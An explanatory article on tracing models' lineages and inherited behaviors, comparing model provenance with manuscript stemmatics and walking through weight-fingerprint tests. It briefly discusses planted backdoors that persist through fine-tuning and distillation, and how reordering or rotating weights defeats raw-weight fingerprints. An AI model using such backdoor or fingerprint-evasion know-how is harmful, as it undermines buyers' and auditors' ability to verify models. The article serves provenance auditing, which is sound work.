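# Tracing inherited behaviors through lineages of fine-tuned and distilled models

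## What a model inherits and how descent happens

Developers build most open language models from other models. They train an existing model further, train a new one to imitate an older one's answers, or merge several. The resulting chain or tree of models is called a lineage. A model can inherit preferences, faults and hidden triggers from earlier models in its lineage without anyone having chosen them. Lineage tracing means finding out which earlier models a given model came from, and which of them gave it a particular behavior.

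An insurer might pay a vendor for a model that answers customers' questions about car repairs. The vendor says it started from a well-known public model, but the insurer's tests show the model recommending one repair chain far more often than the chain's competitors. The public model may already have had that leaning, or the vendor may have trained on answers from another model, a teacher, that had it. The vendor's own example conversations may also have come from a client with ties to the chain. Chance could explain the result too, since forty test questions can give a lopsided count by luck, and a training run can produce a quirk that a second run, with the examples in a different random order, would not reproduce. The remedy depends on the source. If the leaning came from the vendor's conversations, that one data set needs to be cleaned and the model trained again, but if it came from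 the public model, everything else the insurer has built on that model is also in doubt.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same problem. A customer who outsources training never sees it happen, and can often reach the finished model only through an API, which accepts text and returns answers. The customer has reason to check that the delivered model and its later updates came from the agreed starting point. The record of a model's origins can be wrong even if nobody lied, because a vendor can omit an entry or a third party can re-upload a model under a new name.

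### How parent and child are linked

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with the text so far to give a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Everything the model has learned is in the weights. A developer starting from scratch sets the weights at random, then adjusts them over an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, costs more than most organizations can afford.

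Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights of a base model and continues training on new data, usually far less of it. The training adjusts the weights in small steps to make the example answers more probable, minimizing the sum of −log p(answer | prompt) over the examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction has about 131,000, less than one percent as many. Whether the developer publishes that correction (the adapter) as a small separate file or adds it into W permanently, fine-tuning produces one child model from one parent.

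By default, a fine-tuned model keeps nearly everything from its base. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) lists the base's knowledge, its tokenizer (the table that cuts text into tokens), its associations and cultural defaults, any memorized training data or planted backdoors, and its license. Câmara founded a company that develops its own models and so has an interest in stressing how little fine-tuning changes. A fine-tuned model usually inherits what is on this list, but fine-tuning can also take things away. It can alter or remove the base's safety training, as Ritch (2026) notes in *Spanner*.

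Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In its simplest form, the teacher answers many prompts and the student trains on the resulting text, as in fine-tuning. Anyone who can query the teacher can do this. In a closer form of imitation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens at each position, typically by minimizing the divergence Σ p(teacher) · log[p(teacher) / p(student)]. This also teaches the student which other tokens the teacher gave high probability. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself, the teacher assigns probabilities to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. This variant is harder for an investigator to trace because a file of teacher-written text may never have existed.

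The student receives none of the teacher's weights. For this reason, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which presents a tool for checking descent from weights, treats distillation as undetectable by any such tool. The student learns the teacher's behavior on the chosen prompts, and it can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that never mentions it (subliminal learning). Most students also have a base model of their own. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, is named after both of its ancestors. Its weights started from a Qwen model, and its training text came from DeepSeek-R1.

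Sources differ on whether all of this counts as descent. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report from Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, counts formal distillation as part of a model's provenance but excludes training on synthetic text that another model happened to write. This distinction may be useful for licensing, but it is hard to defend when tracing a behavior, because a model can pick up a leaning from another model's text whatever the developer called the procedure. "Distillation" here therefore covers both.

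Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training. One common recipe starts from a shared base B and adds a portion of each model's difference from B: W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B) + …, where the developer chooses each λ. Other recipes discard some of the differences at random or resolve sign conflicts between them. The merged model gets a share of each parent's weights, but its behavior may not combine theirs in the same proportions. Because it has more than one parent, its lineage is not a tree.

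Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits each, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The quantized model inherits almost everything from the original, including its defects. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine similarity of 0.998 between sampled weights from Mistral-7B and a roughly 4-bit copy, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Coarser rounding changes the weights more. On Ritch's scale, where unrelated models are about 1.57 apart, 8-bit rounding moved a model by 0.020 and 3-bit rounding by 0.528. The 8-bit figure is close to the effect of a hundred steps of fine-tuning (0.018). A small distance between weights does not guarantee that a given behavior stayed the same.

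### Traits, backdoors and access

A trait is a measurable behavioral tendency defined by a fixed test. An impression that a model favors one repair chain is too vague to trace, so an investigator might measure the share of its answers that name the chain across 500 customer questions. The investigator can then run the same test, with the same questions, settings and counting rule, on the base model, a suspected teacher and unrelated models.

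A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a date, so ordinary testing usually misses it. Chang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts, and others in which backdoors passed from teacher to student through distillation. Researchers deliberately built all of these backdoors, and designed some of them to last, so the experiments show that models can inherit backdoors but not how often they do.

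What an investigator can do depends on their access to the model. White-box access means having the weights. Gray-box access means seeing only output probabilities. In Ogawa and colleagues' version, the investigator supplies a prompt and an answer and gets back the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer. Black-box access means seeing only generated text. Buyers rarely receive weights, as Câmara observes, but access can differ between models in a lineage. The insurer may have only text from the delivered model but be able to download the weights of the declared base model.

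### Related, earlier, or responsible

Discussions of model descent often conflate three questions: whether two models are related, which came first, and whether a given trait passed from one to the other. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions can be useless for answering another.

If the insurer finds that the delivered model's answers closely resemble those of a public model, this suggests that the two are related, but the public model could be the parent, a child or a sibling. Similarity scores between outputs are the same whichever model comes first in the comparison, so, as Ogawa and colleagues point out, they cannot show which model descends from the other. The direction matters for risk because fine-tuning passes the parent's flaws to the child, but flaws that first arise in the child do not affect the parent.

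Even when we know for certain that one model learned from another, we can't conclude that it inherited a particular trait. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher. Across 76 pairs of prompts, the teacher's censorship score was about 45 points higher on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls. Students trained on its outputs improved at financial reasoning, but their censorship stayed at the level of the American base model before distillation. The study covers only one trait and one teacher, and it comes from CTGT, a company with its own models to promote, but it is still a clear counterexample to the inference that a model has the same faults as the one it learned from.

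It is just as easy to assume that a child inherited a trait from its parent when each picked it up separately, for instance because their developers used the same public data set. Chang and colleagues allow for this kind of complication in Nvidia's Nemotron models. They sort 46 of them by documented base weights: 27 from Qwen, ten from Nvidia's own models and nine from Llama. A Nemotron model with no Qwen weights may still have been trained on text that Qwen models generated.

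### The public record of descent

Much of what is known about model lineages comes from Hugging Face's website, the Hub, which hosts most openly released models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the Hub and joined them into family trees wherever an uploader had declared a parent. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, a modest example, had 147 members over five generations. The base model had eighteen children, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized copies. Only two of these children, both fine-tunes, had descendants. Some other lineages on the Hub ran to nearly forty generations.

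Laufer and colleagues then measured family resemblance by turning each model's metadata (its license, languages, task and other tags) into a list of weighted terms and computing how much the lists overlapped. Related models were more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were more alike than distant ones. But siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent, which random mutation in an asexual species would not produce. The researchers interpret this as a sign that changes are fast and that children of the same parent tend to change in the same direction. For example, licenses changed on about 15% of parent–child links, mostly from restrictive towards permissive terms.

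The measurements cover descriptions of models, not their weights or answers, so this finding is not about behavior. Some of the similarity between sibling models may even come from software, since many libraries fill in metadata automatically at upload, and about 30% of derivative models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

The declarations are voluntary. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, an uploader can name a base model in the model card, the file that describes a model. The Hub recognizes four relations to the base model: fine-tune, adapter, quantized version and merge. It has no relation for the teacher of a distilled model. Hugging Face does not require a card, and nobody verifies the parent that an uploader enters.

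Most uploaded models don't declare a base model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licenses, found a base-model tag on 29.6% of 1.92 million models and a training-data tag on only 7.1%. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on model storage, found lineage tags on 25.8% of 2.75 million repositories in March 2026. Popular models are tagged more often, but even in the top fifth by downloads, 54.3% lacked this information, and below the 40th percentile the share was consistently above 88%. Some of these models have no parent to declare because they were trained from scratch.

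A model's documentation can name the wrong parent. Ritch used weights to audit a set of open models on the Hub and found several whose declared parents may be incorrect. Even the notes to one benchmark for lineage tests list Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of an Nvidia reasoning model whose own card names DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In the survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40% of those who publish models and 45% of those who use them named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing lineage. Both groups mostly relied on metadata and the maker's reputation to check a base model, rather than on technical inspection.

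Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the Hub, with roughly 180 to 210 more added each day in the first seven months of 2026. A fault in a widely used Qwen base model could pass to a great many models, and the count can include only derivatives whose descent somebody recorded or worked out.

### An undeclared base: Composer 2

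Companies can also release commercial products without naming the models they were built on. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, an outside developer discovered this within hours of the launch by routing Cursor's network traffic through a local server and finding the Kimi model's identifier in a request. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees instead. Cursor has acknowledged the descent. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base", and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model, chosen after internal tests.

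The report also shows how much training can separate a model from its parent. Cursor continued the pretraining on a mix of data dominated by code, fine-tuned on selected programming tasks, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A Cursor employee said the base accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining. Cursor had commercial rights through a partner, Fireworks, so using the base did not breach its license. A stray identifier and an admission established where the weights came from, but nothing in the episode shows whether Composer 2 inherited any particular behavior from Kimi.

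Most inquiries will have neither. In July 2025 an anonymous group published evidence from model weights that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

An investigator in the insurer's position therefore needs a method, and the oldest ones come from people who reconstruct how scribes copied texts and how genomes diverged. Following their logic, the investigator first tests whether the delivered model is related to its declared base and to other candidates, then arranges the relatives in a tree and looks for evidence of which descended from which. Teachers require a separate search because they pass on no weights. The investigator then asks how the trait could have passed through training data, how strongly each generation shows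 it, whether a backdoor came with it, and which ancestor best accounts for it. Some of the history will be unrecoverable, so the investigator has to decide how strong a claim the remaining evidence supports before putting it to the vendor.

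## How the copying histories of texts and genomes are reconstructed

Before printing, texts survived by being copied by hand. Each scribe usually repeated the mistakes in the copy they worked from and added new ones. Genomes change similarly, since an organism passes on the mutations it inherited along with a few of its own. Most ancestral texts and genomes are lost, so researchers in both fields must infer the family tree from differences among those that survive. Biologists, textual scholars and historical linguists developed rules for this independently, as Minaka (2018) notes in *Tree and Network in Systematics, Stemmatics, and Linguistics*.

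Textual scholars call a surviving copy a witness and the copy its scribe worked from its exemplar. A reading is whatever a witness has at a particular place in the text. The stemma is the family tree of the copies, and the archetype at its top is the latest copy from which all the survivors descend. The archetype is usually lost, and it may already have contained mistakes.

### Shared errors and shared original readings

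The main method for reconstructing how texts were copied is named after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century German philologist who contributed little to it. Paul Maas set it out as a system in 1927. Its other name, the method of common errors, describes it better. Two copies that share a mistake probably both got it from an earlier copy. A shared correct word doesn't show how they are related, because both scribes may have copied accurately from different earlier copies. Many scholars speak of shared innovations instead of errors, because the method also uses deliberate changes.

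In a chapter of the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020), Paolo Chiesa works out how the three main manuscripts of Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius are related. They are now in St. Gallen (S), London (L) and Valenciennes (V). Where S has the Latin words *ac talibus* ("and such"), L and V both have *actibus*, which makes no sense there. Two scribes are unlikely to have produced the same nonsense by accident, so Chiesa concludes that L and V go back to a lost copy that was not an ancestor of S. L and V also share *nimium* ("too much") where Seneca wrote the rarer word *mimum* ("mime"). Chiesa gives this little weight, because any scribe might replace an unfamiliar word with a common one that looks like it. All three manuscripts have a form of *fama* where Seneca wrote *Fabam*, part of the name of a lowbrow stage show. Chiesa infers that all three descend from a copy that already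 had this mistake, though here too a familiar word has replaced an unfamiliar one. A line of verse is garbled in S but intact in L and V, so neither L nor V descends from S.

Maas called the errors that can support such arguments *Leitfehler*, or indicative errors. According to *Error, indicative or significant*, an entry in an online lexicon of the field, an indicative error must be hard for several scribes to make independently and hard for a later scribe to correct. Scholars often disagree about which errors qualify. Some now treat whether an error is indicative as a matter of degree and give each reading a weight.

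The method is also somewhat circular, because the scholar needs to know which readings are errors to draw the tree, but often wants the tree to find out which readings are errors. In 1926 Henri Quentin, a Benedictine monk editing the Latin Bible, proposed grouping manuscripts by all their differences, without first judging which were errors, and only then asking where the origin lay. Agreements found this way show which copies belong together, but they give an unrooted tree, which doesn't show where the origin lies. Critics object that scribes make most small changes independently, so counting them all adds mostly noise. *variations on tree reconstruction* quotes the philologist Paolo Trovato, who thinks a scholar has to set such variants aside before building a reliable stemma.

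### A worked example with six copies

This invented example is modeled on one in Jurczak's *Testing stemmata against the evidence* (2026). Six copies of a short text, A to F, differ at ten places.

| Place | A | B | C | D | E | F | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mill | mill | hill | hill | hill | hill | AB |
| 2 | grey | grey | green | green | green | green | AB |
| 3 | wept | wept | slept | slept | slept | slept | AB |
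| 4 | north | north | north | south | south | south | ABC |
| 5 | ten | ten | ten | two | two | two | ABC |
| 6 | gold | gold | gold | cold | cold | gold | DE |
| 7 | river | river | river | road | road | river | DE |
| 8 | spoke | spoke | spoke | broke | broke | spoke | DE |
| 9 | dawn | dusk | dusk | dawn | dawn | dawn | BC |
| 10 | bread | bread | beer | beer | bread | bread | CD |

The copies divide into two groups at each place, and the last column names one of the two. Five candidate groups appear across the ten places. AB and DE appear three times each, ABC twice, and BC and CD once each.

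Two groups cannot belong to the same tree if they cross, meaning that some copies are in both, some only in one, some only in the other, and some in neither. AB and BC cross because B is in both, A is only in AB, C is only in BC, and the rest are in neither. CD crosses ABC, DE and BC. The other pairs are compatible. For example, AB lies inside ABC, and DE shares no members with either.

Among the sets of groups that contain no crossing pair, the best-supported tree keeps the one supported by the most places. It maximizes Σ w(g)·y(g), where w(g) is the number of places that support group g and y(g) is 1 if the tree keeps the group and 0 if it doesn't, subject to y(g) + y(h) ≤ 1 for every crossing pair g and h. Here that set is AB, ABC and DE, with eight places. Replacing AB with BC would reduce the total to six.

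A theorem that Peter Buneman published in 1971 turns this list of groups into a tree. A set of splits forms the branches of some tree exactly when no two of them cross, and there is only one such tree. For the six copies it looks like this:

```
A                     D
 \                   /
  o-----o-----o-----o
 /      |     |      \
B       C     F       E
```

Each circle is a lost copy, and cutting any of the three lines between circles separates one of the chosen groups from the rest of the copies. Places 9 and 10 need another explanation. Two scribes may have made the same change by chance, one may have restored an older reading, or one may have looked at a second copy.

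The search gets much harder in principle as collections grow, but Jurczak's program solved a tradition of 54 manuscripts with 1,425 candidate groups in seconds. Damaged copies cause another problem, because three groups with gaps can be compatible in pairs even when no tree fits all three.

### Choosing the root

The drawing doesn't show where the copying began. To root the tree, an editor has to decide which readings are original. Suppose the editor judges that F has the original reading everywhere. Then A and B share the innovation "mill", A, B and C share "north", and D and E share "cold". The archetype therefore has three branches: ABC, DE and F.

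Now suppose that A has the original readings. "Mill" is then what the author wrote, so it is no longer evidence that A and B are close relatives. The innovation is "hill", which puts C, D, E and F in one family. Within that family, "south" groups D, E and F, and "cold" groups D and E. The archetype's three branches are now A, B and the family of C, D, E and F. The unrooted tree has not changed, but F, which had its own direct line from the archetype, is now two levels down.

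Counting copies does not reliably identify the original reading. The copies are split three to three at places 4 and 5, and even a clear majority may all descend from one faulty exemplar.

The same thing happened with a real poem, Jean Renart's *Lai de l'Ombre*, which survives in seven manuscripts. Jurczak found a single stable unrooted tree for it. A two-branch classification by the French medievalist Joseph Bédier and a three-branch one by Quentin are both this tree with different roots, except that Quentin also proposed a second source for one manuscript. When departures were counted from the text Bédier printed, a third root, which separates manuscripts A and B from the other five, had the most shared departures, with 276 against 258 for Bédier's root and 255 for Quentin's. But Bédier had printed the text of A, so wherever the other five differed from A and its near relative B, they were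 counted as departing from the original. When departures were counted from the majority reading instead, all three roots tied.

An editor's judgment about a few passages sometimes determines how witnesses are grouped into families. In a ninth-century life of Louis the Pious, two passages appear in only three of the seven complete witnesses. The editor judged them authentic, which means the other four witnesses belong to a branch that left them out. If the editor had judged them additions, the three witnesses containing them would have formed a family instead.

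Biologists usually root a tree with an outgroup, a species they already know branched off before the ones they are studying. They place the root where the outgroup joins the tree. Texts rarely have a comparable outgroup, and the *Handbook of Stemmatology* says the technique is of little use for manuscripts.

### Trees from distances, changes and probabilities

Neighbor joining, which Naruya Saitou and Masatoshi Nei introduced in 1987, starts from a table of distances. For the six copies, the distance is the number of places at which two of them differ:

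| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 1 | – | 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 4 | – | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 9 | 10 | 6 | – | 1 | 4 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | – | 3 |
| F | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | – |

The method computes an adjusted score for each pair, because a copy that has changed very little is close to everything and could be joined to the wrong item if distance alone decided. The score is Q(X, Y) = (n − 2)·d(X, Y) − R(X) − R(Y), where n is the number of items, d is the distance between two items, and R is the sum of an item's distances to all the others. A and B score 4·1 − 28 − 30 = −54. D and E score the same, and every other pair scores higher. The program joins A and B, replaces them with a new point U, and sets the distance from U to any other copy K at [d(A, K) + d(B, K) − d(A, B)] / 2. It then repeats the calculation and joins D and E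 next.

At this stage C is four away from the point that joins A and B, and also four away from F. The adjusted scores for these pairings are −23 and −18 respectively, so C goes with A and B. This produces the same tree as the compatible groups did. The method is fast and can handle hundreds of copies, but a distance table does not record *which* readings two copies share.

Maximum parsimony keeps the readings and, for any proposed tree, finds the smallest number of changes that would produce the ones at the tips. The program then selects the tree with the lowest total. In the example, places 1 to 8 need one change each on the tree drawn above, while places 9 and 10 need two each, which makes twelve. If B and C formed a pair instead of A and B, place 9 would need one change fewer, but places 1 to 3 would need one more each, for a total of fourteen. Compatibility counts only the places that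 fit a tree exactly, whereas parsimony also uses the others and adds their extra changes to the total.

Scoring one tree is quick, but the number of possible trees grows too fast to score them all. Six copies allow 105 fully branched unrooted trees, and ten allow more than two million. Teemu Roos, who describes these methods in the same *Handbook of Stemmatology*, says that programs can guarantee the best answer for only about a dozen copies, and beyond that they must search selectively. Parsimony can also go wrong when two unrelated lines have both changed a great deal. They accumulate so many chance agreements that the method may group them together, which biologists call long-branch attraction.

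Likelihood methods deal with this by assigning probabilities to changes. In one simple model for a place with two possible readings, the probability that the two ends of a branch differ is ½(1 − e^(−2t)), where t is the expected number of changes along the branch. With t = 0.05, this is about 0.048 for one branch, and the probability of the same change on two such branches is about 0.002. Such a coincidence is much more probable on long branches. A program adds up the probabilities of every combination of readings the lost copies could have had at each place, multiplies the results over all places, and looks for the tree and branch lengths that make the surviving readings most probable.

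Bayesian inference combines this with a prior probability for each tree:

P(tree | readings) ∝ P(readings | tree) × P(tree)

Researchers commonly start by treating all trees as equally likely. The program then moves from tree to tree, visiting each in proportion to its probability given the readings. The share of visited trees that contain a group is the probability of that group. That probability holds only under the chosen model of change, and scribes do not alter words the way mutation alters DNA.

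The other methods need a separate measure of uncertainty, usually the bootstrap, which Joseph Felsenstein brought into biology in 1985. The program draws ten places at random from a table of ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so some places appear twice and others drop out. It builds a tree from the new table, repeats this hundreds of times, and reports how often each group appears. In the example, only places 4 and 5 support ABC. Both drop out with probability (8/10)^10, or about 11%, so ABC can appear in at most about 89% of the trees. Three places support AB, and all three drop out only about 3% of the time.

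The bootstrap treats every place as independent evidence. If one scribe rewrote a sentence and the table splits that sentence into five places, the single change counts five times, and the group looks better supported than it is. A high bootstrap percentage also does not show that the method itself suits the material.

### Results where the true history is known

Researchers can rarely check a stemma, the family tree of a text's copies, because nobody recorded who copied what. An exception is *Heinrichi*, a benchmark for which volunteers copied a Finnish text by hand under controlled conditions while the organizers recorded which copy each volunteer worked from. The benchmark has 37 copies and 1,208 places where they differ. Jurczak reran the main methods on it and scored each resulting tree by how closely it matched the true one.

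| Method | Agreement with the true tree (%) |
|---|---|
| Neighbor joining | 67.9 |
| Maximum parsimony | 81.7 |
| Bayesian consensus | 82.2 |
| Exact compatibility | 79.1–82.3 |
| Semstem (a method made for texts) | 81.1–83.9 |

Compatibility's score is a range because twelve trees tied for the most support. The Bayesian runs had not converged, so their score is only indicative. Differences of a point or two between the leading methods mean little on a single text, but parsimony's lead of nearly fourteen points over neighbor joining is substantial. It agrees with an earlier comparison on three artificial traditions, in which parsimony also did better on the large and complex ones. Finding the provably heaviest set of groups did not make the tree more accurate. Parsimony and compatibility made largely the same mistakes, as one would expect of two methods that use the same ambiguous evidence.

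Jurczak also gave the table, with the copies' names removed, to fifteen language models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82.5 over six runs, level with the best methods, while the other models that returned a tree scored 7 to 30 points below exact compatibility. The evidence the models gave for their groups was less reliable. Of the 306 checkable pieces that eight models cited, only 41% were readings found in all the copies the model listed and in no others. A language model can suggest a tree worth testing, but someone still has to count the readings to check the evidence for it.

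### Bédier's objection to two-branched trees

In 1928 Bédier reported that 105 of the 110 stemmata he had collected from editions of French texts divided into exactly two branches at the top. When a stemma has three branches, the editor has to accept a reading that two of them share, but when it has only two, the editor settles every disagreement by judgment. Bédier suspected that editors unconsciously wanted this freedom and kept merging manuscript families until only two were left.

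The loss of manuscripts is a more innocent explanation for two-branched trees. *On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) simulates traditions in which every manuscript has some chance of producing a copy and some chance of disappearing in each short period. The model suggests that up to 99% of the manuscripts of French tales of chivalry are gone. When so much disappears, an archetype that had many direct copies may have surviving descendants through only two of them. Jurczak reports that a later version of the model produced two-branched trees 65% of the time, compared with 77% of 117 stemmata that editors had drawn for Old French romances. Loss may therefore account for most of the two-branched trees, but probably not all of them.

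Tree-building methods may produce some of the remaining two-way branchings. Suppose three scribes independently copy the same exemplar. If the text is long enough, two of them will make the same slip, and their copies will appear to form a group. Because this false group doesn't conflict with any genuine one, a method that accepts every compatible group will accept it and turn a three-way branching into a two-way one. The remedy is to require more support for a group than coincidence would produce. The same mistake could make two of a vendor's three fine-tunes look more closely related to each other than to the third, when all three came separately from the same base.

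Jurczak then tested whether editors' own evidence supports the top division they drew. The test used the variants printed for fourteen texts in a German series of Latin editions published between 1877 and 1919. A division counted as supported if every branch with more than one manuscript appeared in at least 90% of bootstrap samples, and as contradicted if a similarly stable group cut across a branch. Four divisions were supported, four were contradicted, and six were undecided. In the works of Ennodius, for instance, the editor set manuscript B apart from all the others, but B shares 211 departures from the printed text with two of them.

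Each of the four supported divisions separated a single manuscript from the rest, so only one branch had to pass the test. The editors' divisions did far better than random divisions of the same manuscripts, but no better than random divisions that also kept all the stable lower groups together. The variants were usually enough to identify close relatives among the manuscripts, but seldom enough to determine how the main branches joined. Editors print only a selection of the variants, so an undecided result may reflect what the editor left out.

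A modern edition of the passion of St. Donatus shows the same contrast within one tree. Six of the editor's twelve families have at least sixteen shared readings each and appear in at least 93% of bootstrap samples. But the top family has 29 members, and no reading is found in all 29 and in none of the other manuscripts.

### Copies with more than one source

All of these trees give each copy a single source, but scribes who cared about their text sometimes used two. Textual scholars call the result contamination, and biologists face a similar problem when bacteria take up genes from other species or when two species interbreed.

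A contaminated copy shares some errors with one family and some with another, so it produces crossing groups. A scribe with good judgment could make contamination nearly invisible by following one exemplar wherever the other was obviously wrong. The finished copy may have so few errors that an editor takes it for the best witness and gives it a branch of its own. Maas wrote that "no specific has yet been discovered" against contamination, meaning no remedy. Chiesa is less pessimistic and treats it as an ordinary historical event that an editor can often detect, even if it makes the family tree unreliable.

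The crossing groups can sometimes show that a manuscript drew on more than one exemplar. Theodor Mommsen, who edited Jordanes' history of the Goths in 1882, put manuscript A in the first of three families. Jurczak counted A's substantive departures from the printed text and found that it shared 22 with the first family alone, 22 with the second alone, 34 with the third alone and 37 with the second and third together. No single exemplar explains that distribution well. A later editor had already placed A in a separate, contaminated branch, but Jurczak read that edition only after obtaining the result.

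In other cases the evidence supports two groupings about equally. For a prologue to the passion of St. Lawrence that survives in seven copies, the Rome manuscript grouped with one Lucca manuscript in 42% of bootstrap samples and with another in 45%. A person who drew the stemma by hand had explained this as correction from a second exemplar. The percentages are consistent with that explanation, but they would look much the same if there were too little data to decide.

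Some programs allow a copy to have two parents. Roos describes one, PhyloDAG, that works reliably for only about 20 to 30 copies because there are so many possible networks. It also assumes that the scribe chooses between the parents anew at every place in the text, while a real scribe would more likely follow one parent for a page and then switch.

### What carries over to language models

In the 2026 paper that introduced the fingerprinting method *Stemma*, models correspond to manuscripts, test questions to points in the text, and a model's choice on each question to a reading.

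The rule about shared innovations also applies to models. Two models that both name Paris as the capital of France need not be related. Two fine-tunes of one public base will also share thousands of odd answers inherited from it, which are no evidence of whether one fine-tune came from the other. Their shared answers suggest a later common ancestor only where they differ from the base's. Even then, both developers may have used the same data set, much as two scribes can make the same easy mistake independently.

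An investigator of models has an advantage over an editor of manuscripts, because a manuscript has a fixed length but a model can be asked more questions. Extra questions about a single subject add less evidence than their number suggests, since one round of training may have changed all the answers together. A model may also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the investigator has to establish its usual answer before treating it like a reading in a manuscript.

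Models' ancestors also survive much more often. The insurer from the earlier example can download the declared base and test it directly, whereas an editor would have to infer the text of a lost archetype. If the declared base is the true base, this largely removes the problem of deciding which readings are original. But tree-building programs usually place every surviving item at the tip of a branch, so a parent appears beside its descendants as if it were their sibling. Finding the direction of descent takes further evidence.

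An ancestor also cannot appear in a tree if it was left out of the comparison. Kapitan (2025), in *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma*, built parsimony trees for thirty manuscripts of an Old Norse saga. The trees placed five nineteenth-century copies from Iceland close to two seventeenth-century manuscripts that had been in Copenhagen since at least the early eighteenth century. Kapitan's likely explanation is a printed edition of 1829, missing from the data, which followed one of the Copenhagen manuscripts and could easily have reached Iceland. A comparison of models can miss an unlisted intermediate in the same way, but release dates may help to expose the gap, as the manuscripts' dates did here.

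The assumption that a good indicative error is hard to remove fits models worst. A scribe generally copies a plausible but wrong word, but a developer can train a habit away without knowing which ancestor it came from. The absence of a parent model's quirk is therefore weaker evidence against descent than the absence of a scribe's error. Models also often have mixed descent, because developers merge them and train them on text from several teachers.

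An investigator who has the base model and the training data can repeat the fine-tuning several times, leave the suspected source out of some runs, and count how often the trait appears. To run a similar experiment, textual scholars had to recruit volunteers to copy texts, and they still could not ask the original scribe to copy the page again from a different exemplar.

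## Testing whether two models are related

The choice of test depends on how much access the investigator has to each model. An investigator with both sets of weights can compare them directly, or run both models on the same texts and compare their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. An investigator with only generated text has to compare answers. The insurer has the declared base model's weights but only text from the model the vendor delivered, so it can use the base model's probabilities to choose good questions for the vendor's model.

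Each test produces a similarity score, which the investigator can interpret only by comparing it with the scores of pairs of unrelated models. Models with no common ancestor still agree a good deal, because their developers trained them on the same languages and on overlapping parts of the web. A high score also does not show which model came first.

### Comparing weights

The simplest white-box test lists all of each model's weights as one long vector and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, a·b / (|a||b|). Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. *HuRef*, which introduced a widely used weight fingerprint, reports that the vector's direction hardly changes once pretraining converges, even through continued pretraining and fine-tuning. Deliberately training a model to change this direction damaged the model.

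A developer can still change the vector a great deal without changing any of the model's answers. A basic feed-forward layer computes φ(xW₁)W₂, where φ acts on each hidden unit separately. Reordering the columns of W₁ and the rows of W₂ in the same way leaves the output identical, but the weights no longer line up with the original's. A basic attention layer also allows such changes, since it uses the query and key matrices only through the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Multiplying both matrices on the right by the same rotation R leaves this product unchanged, because R·Rᵀ is the identity. *HuRef* therefore compares three quantities that these changes don't affect, called invariant terms, instead of the raw weights.

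Long retraining weakens both scores. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2-7B with models that other developers had made from it. The last column shows the REEF score, which uses activations.

| Descendant of Llama-2-7B | Further training (tokens) | Raw weights | Invariant terms | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
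| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.011 | 0.255 | 0.995 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 |

Some of the raw-weight figures look doubtful. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.000 for WizardMath where Zhang and colleagues report 0.025, and 0.686 for Code Llama where they report 0.011. The two teams may have handled added vocabulary or mismatched layers differently. Whatever the reason, an investigator can't safely apply one implementation's threshold to another's scores. The invariant terms were also less robust in practice than in theory. When Zhang and colleagues reordered Llama-2-7B's weights, its invariant-term score fell to 0.19, although Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B stayed above 0.98.

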